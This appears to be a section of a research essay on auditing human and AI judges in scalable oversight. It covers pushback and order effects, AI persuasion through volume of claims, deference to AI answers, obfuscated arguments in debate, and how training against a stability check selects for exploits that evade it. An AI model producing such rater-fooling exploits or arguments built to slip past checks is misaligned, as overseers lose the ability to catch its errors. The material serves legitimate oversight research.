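An auditor should measure the effect of order on the actual arguments under review, because a control that uses two identical texts may not reveal it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges always declared a tie between two identical plain answers, in either order, but order did affect their verdicts when only one of the answers displayed citations.

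### Pushing back against a verdict

*Jagged Judges* also tested whether nine AI judges stand by disputed verdicts, using 14 tasks that included judging safety and toxicity. The researchers challenged each verdict for ten turns, for example by falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed. Averaged over the nine judges, this claim changed 19% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task.

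Another AI model that adapted its arguments to the conversation changed between 62% and 91% of verdicts. These figures count a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. When changes were measured turn by turn, about half the verdicts had changed after ten turns. The researchers chose mostly borderline items. In a check on one dataset, the simpler challenges changed a smaller share of verdicts on ordinary items, but the adaptive persuaders changed almost the same share.

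Some judges that were steady under harmless changes still changed their verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed about 2% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated a question, added a random string or swapped the order, but 44% under sustained pressure.

An auditor should report the effect of pushback separately from the effects of rewording and reordering, because pushback isn't an invariance test. If three independent reviewers really had disagreed, the judges would have had a good reason to think again. Their mistake was to believe a false claim that the reviewers disagreed.

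These studies are also among the few that can show whether unstable verdicts are more likely to be wrong. *Jagged Judges* reports that 56% to 63% of changes under the simpler challenges, and 70% under the adaptive persuaders, moved away from the correct label. But if most first verdicts are right, most changes will be for the worse even when right and wrong verdicts are equally likely to change.

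Dutta and Moharir give the figures needed to separate the two. Taking human preferences as the standard, 68% of their judges' first verdicts were right. Challenges against the first verdict reversed 45% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. The probability that a reversed verdict had been wrong is therefore

$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.54}{0.32 \times 0.54 + 0.68 \times 0.45} \approx 0.36$$

In this experiment, a reversal raised the probability that the first verdict was wrong only from 32% to 36%, so instability was a very weak sign of error. The experiment tested two older models under direct pressure, so it doesn't show that sensitivity to neutral rewording would be equally uninformative.

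### From AI judges to people

An AI judge doesn't remember earlier conversations, and a researcher can repeat a question ten times at little cost. People remember earlier questions, get tired and expect to be paid. They may also be less consistent. Dutta and Moharir's AI judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when shown the same pair again, a far lower rate than that of the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. An audit of people therefore depends much more on its repeat group.

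In one of the closest human examples, Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 100, with the order randomised. The answer shown second scored about 2.6 points higher. Over 20 trials, people worked faster but their ratings didn't drift, which is mildly reassuring about short sessions. A single rater's scores were unreliable, and it took about nine raters per answer to approach good agreement.

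AI judges might still help an auditor choose what to test on people. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) asked people and 11 models whether sentences were positive or negative overall after a clause with the opposite sentiment was added. The models' responses correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher. But the added clauses often contained new facts. Someone who reads "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends" has good reason to find it less positive than the first half alone. The study therefore shows that people and models weigh mixed information somewhat similarly, but it doesn't show that models can predict which neutral rewordings will sway people.

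*Cognitive Science*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda, calls for experiments with people on how small changes to the input affect scalable oversight, a closely related question. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily judge, for example by having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. These methods depend on results not changing drastically when the input changes slightly. AISI says it knows of no prior human experiments on this.

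Broukhim and colleagues' order experiment is relevant, but it used ordinary chatbot answers and gave raters no help from a second AI system. The hospital audit could address AISI's question more directly if raters also read a second system's criticism of the safety argument. The auditor would reword the argument and the criticism separately to find out which made the verdict unstable.

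## Which exploits pass the test, and which sound arguments fail it?

An argument can pass every comparison in the hospital audit and still be wrong. Suppose it claims that the requests in the trial were sampled randomly, when staff chose only simple ones. Every neutral version repeats the false claim, and raters can't check how the hospital chose the requests, so they accept the argument equally often in every wording.

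### Persuading people with many claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy they tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

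It also made the models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. The share of claims rated accurate was 62% with that instruction and 78% without it. (Another model did most of the rating, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.)

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, so optimisation can increase them without anyone asking for them. In another experiment, a reward model predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, and open-source chatbots sent the highest-scoring reply. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims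 fell by 2.2 points.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that newer models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, at least against debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

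Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen averages are weak evidence on their own, but accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. People hardly noticed the difference, since the share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with feeling that the persuader had lied.

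Rewording would probably not expose this kind of persuasion, because a faithful rewording keeps all 37 claims. If the auditor cuts them to 12, acceptance might fall because raters have lost 25 good reasons. Waiting doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones either. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

These experiments measured political opinions, not approval of AI outputs, but a rater who reads a long safety report faces a similarly large number of claims. An auditor could check a few of them at random. If 30% are false, a sample of five will include at least one false claim about 83% of the time. Checking claims requires outside evidence, which the invariance test was meant to make unnecessary.

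### A mistake that survives most rewordings

Raters can also share an error of reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so for any two statements $A$ and $B$,

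$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \le \Pr(A)$$

An AI system could benefit from the same mistake by adding detail to a forecast. "The pump will fail in January when the pipes freeze" may sound more likely than "the pump will fail in January".

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that people were misreading the word "and". In "we invited friends and colleagues", the word covers everyone who is either. He and Kahneman tested this, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They asked separate groups of students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The experiments differed in how many other descriptions each student judged. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated part of the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). The table shows the average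 estimates.

| Description | 2001, one other description | 2001, no others | 2001, five others | 2021, no others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested | not tested |

In the 2001 study, the clearer phrases removed the error when students judged nothing else, but not when they had other descriptions to compare. In the larger replication, "and are" didn't remove the error even when participants had nothing else to judge. The error also depends on the case, as the replication found no sign of it for a second character, James, whose upbringing suggested an artist. Participants judged how likely he was to be a Republican.

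Mellers and Hertwig's paper describes earlier experiments in which the conjunction fallacy disappeared when the same person estimated how many of 200 women fit each statement. Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the simpler statement helped less, and 57% of people still committed the fallacy. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports fewer errors when participants had mild incentives, and far fewer when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three.

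An auditor who tried several phrases containing "and" could therefore pass an argument that relies on this fallacy. The wordings most likely to expose it make the relation between the two statements obvious, and an auditor would probably think of them only after suspecting the mistake. Psychologists have studied this fallacy for decades, but nobody has a list of wordings that expose errors not yet discovered.

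Experts can share an error too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Physicists abandoned the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, and rephrasing the case for the aether would probably not have changed their minds.

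### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

If an exploit relies on haste, giving raters more time should weaken it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether time and research help people catch an AI system's mistakes. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct, read the answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

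The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. About 74% of their final answers were correct, so they would have done just as well by copying the AI every time. Half the participants also received research suggestions from the AI, but these made no significant difference overall.

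Participants' notes suggest this happened because several of them treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support for the AI. One reported finding nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of the extra confidence may have been reasonable. If research exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, someone who finds nothing should raise their estimate of the probability that the AI is right from 75% to about 79%, even in cases where the AI is wrong.

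Whatever the reason, support for the wrong answers grew with the extra time that should have reduced it. The participants were not specialists, and the AI was an early model, so experts might do better. Still, people who defer to an AI system whenever they are unsure will give very stable verdicts without checking anything. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an older experiment and suggest that this habit explains some of the apparent success of people working with AI. Deference works while the AI is usually right, but it offers no protection on the questions the AI gets wrong.

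### Arguments too long to check

Debate between two AI systems is meant to help judges catch mistakes, because each system has a reason to point out the other's errors. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the method with human debaters and found that it can fail on long arguments, because a dishonest debater could often build one with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate.

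The debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then supports that claim with further claims, and so on. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims will be false, but the debater doesn't know which. The opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

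If one step in 100 is false and a judge has time to check ten at random, the judge has a 10% chance of finding it. Rewording all 100 steps doesn't make the false one any easier to find. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical, since every step the judge checks is right instead of nearly every step. In one physics debate, the largest disagreement over any of the final steps was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%.

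Testing a deliberately broken version of the argument gives the audit some protection. If an auditor adds an error to step 57 and raters accept the argument just as often, their approval is poor evidence that the other steps are right. But raters would also miss an error added to a sound argument of 100 steps, so rejecting every argument that fails this test would mean rejecting some correct ones.

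### Sound arguments that fail

Rewriting can also damage a good argument. Suppose a proof has four steps, where the third relies on the first two and the fourth relies on the third. Only 2 of the 24 possible orders put every step after the ones it relies on. An auditor who shuffles the steps will usually make the proof much harder to follow, so they can't tell from a fall in acceptance whether it is sound.

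Some points also take time to understand. Imagine that an AI system recommends treatment A over treatment B on the basis of these results:

| | Mild cases cured | Severe cases cured | All cases cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75 of 100 |
| Treatment B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84 of 100 |

Treatment A did better in both groups. Treatment B did better overall only because most of its patients had mild cases. If the patients were otherwise alike, recommending Treatment A is sound, but a hurried rater may look at the overall results and reject the recommendation. Like the long proof in the discussion of fatigue, it would gain support if raters had more time.

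Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify. Much of their confidence may come from experience with similar cases. Rewording the argument plainly can't give lay raters that experience, and they may accept or reject the argument because of how assured it sounds. On close questions of value, raters may have no settled preference, and their verdicts may depend on the wording even when nobody has made a mistake.

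### Does a legitimate verdict have to be stable?

These cases rule out a strict stability requirement. A well-rested rater who follows a proof in its proper order has good grounds for accepting it, even if the same rater would have rejected it when tired.

A weaker requirement is still defensible. It applies when a question has a right answer and acceptance of an argument falls well below its original level after rewording, even though the new version gives the same reasons and is just as easy to follow. In that case, the developer shouldn't rely on the original approval until there is independent support for the conclusion, such as a calculation, an experiment or a specialist's check of the argument.

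An auditor can test whether the versions are equally easy to follow by asking raters a few questions about the argument. If raters who read the plain version understand the argument as well as those who read the original but accept it less often, difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference. The auditor should set these questions, like the audit's other rules, before seeing any verdicts.

This requirement applies only to verdicts that change, so it gives no reason to trust the stable verdicts on Linda or on the hospital argument, which contains a false claim.

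### How much does a failed check mean?

The number of sound arguments that fail matters a lot when exploits are rare. Suppose that 5% of outputs are exploits, and that the check flags 60% of exploits and 15% of sound outputs. Out of 2,000 outputs, 100 are exploits and 1,900 are sound. The check flags 60 exploits and 285 sound outputs, so the probability that a flagged output is an exploit is

$$\frac{60}{60+285} \approx 17\%$$

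Among the outputs that pass, 40 of 1,655 are exploits, or about 2.4%.

Rejecting every flagged output would stop 60 exploits but also discard 285 sound outputs. Sending the flagged outputs for closer review makes more sense, because reviewers would find 60 exploits among those 345 outputs, compared with about 17 among 345 chosen at random.

Now suppose the developer trains the AI system to avoid the check, and detection falls from 60% to 10%. The other figures stay the same.

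| | Exploits flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Flagged outputs that are exploits | Unflagged outputs that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 17% | 2.4% |
| After training | 10 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 3.4% | 5.3% |

After training, a flagged output is less likely to be an exploit than an unflagged one, so reviewers would find fewer exploits by checking flagged outputs than by checking the same number of outputs chosen at random.

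Training would probably also reduce false alarms, because the system loses reward when the check flags a sound output. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2%, about 21% of flagged outputs would be exploits, slightly more than before training. The check would still miss 90 of the 100 exploits, and the system might have reduced false alarms by avoiding demanding arguments.

### Why training favours stable exploits

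Detection can fall this far without any single exploit becoming harder to catch, and without the AI system knowing that the check exists. Suppose five in six exploits are fragile and have a 70% chance of being flagged, while the sixth is stable and has a 10% chance. The check catches 60% overall. If each round of training removes flagged outputs and makes the system produce more of what remains, 30% of the fragile exploits survive the round, compared with 90% of the stable ones. The ratio of fragile to stable exploits therefore falls by a factor of three each round, from 5:1 at the start to 5:81 after four rounds, when the check catches only about 13% of exploits.

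Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval has a similar effect even without a stability check. Raters mark down the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are mostly the ones raters are least likely to catch. Adding the check would then favour errors that raters miss in every wording the developer tries.

They are mainly concerned about AI systems that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. In most fields, later experiments expose many mistakes, but here a developer could release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes unfamiliar to human reviewers, and similar systems to repeat each other's mistakes. Ten papers that support the same conclusion would then be weaker evidence than they appear, because all ten might rely on the same false assumption.

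Bowkis and colleagues predict this effect of training but don't measure it. They suggest an experiment in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. This would give developers a rough idea of how much their reviewers miss, but errors that have survived long training could be harder to find than deliberately planted ones.

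A developer can slow this selection by keeping the check out of training and saving some rewordings for a final audit. New rewordings can catch an output that relies on a particular phrase, but they are much less useful against a false claim that appears in every version. The selection resumes if the developer keeps retraining the system after failed audits until it passes one.

### Arguments that survive a few wrong human answers

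Another approach assumes that people will make some mistakes and accepts only arguments that can survive them. A proposal for strengthening AI debate works this way. Alice argues that a claim is true, Bob argues that it is false, and a person answers the smaller questions that settle the debate. Bob may choose some of those questions and replace the person's answers with his own. If $R(x)=1$ marks the questions he chooses, he must keep to the limit

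$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(R(x)=1\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution that gives how often each question comes up, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of human answers that might be wrong. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if she has an argument that still works no matter which share $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong.

Suppose an argument depends on 100 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, so Bob can change two answers. If the argument is a single chain of 100 steps, one change defeats it. If it has five separate lines of reasoning with 20 questions each, any of which would establish the conclusion, two changes leave at least three lines intact. The rule would therefore block many obfuscated arguments, but it would also block a correct proof that needs all 100 steps.

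The result depends heavily on the choice of $\mu$. People might answer 99.9% of everyday questions correctly and still get every question like the Linda problem wrong. If trained debaters steer towards those questions, the error rate in the debate could be close to 100%. The developer could define $\mu$ by the questions that trained debaters ask, which are easy to record. But the claim that people seldom get those questions wrong would still be an assumption.

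A broad distribution can also give Bob too much power. If $\mu$ covers a million equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, he can change 1,000 answers. An argument about one topic may depend on only 50 of them. If Bob chooses after learning the topic, he can change all 50 and defeat any argument Alice makes.

The most basic objection is that measuring $\varepsilon$ requires knowing the right answers, and these methods are for questions where nobody knows them. A developer can sometimes get better answers by giving a team of experts more time, and use those to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. This doesn't help if the experts share the judges' mistake. The developer could instead raise $\varepsilon$ until the system can no longer do useful work and then lower it slightly. But that would set $\varepsilon$ by how much caution the developer can tolerate, and people's real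 error rate could be higher.
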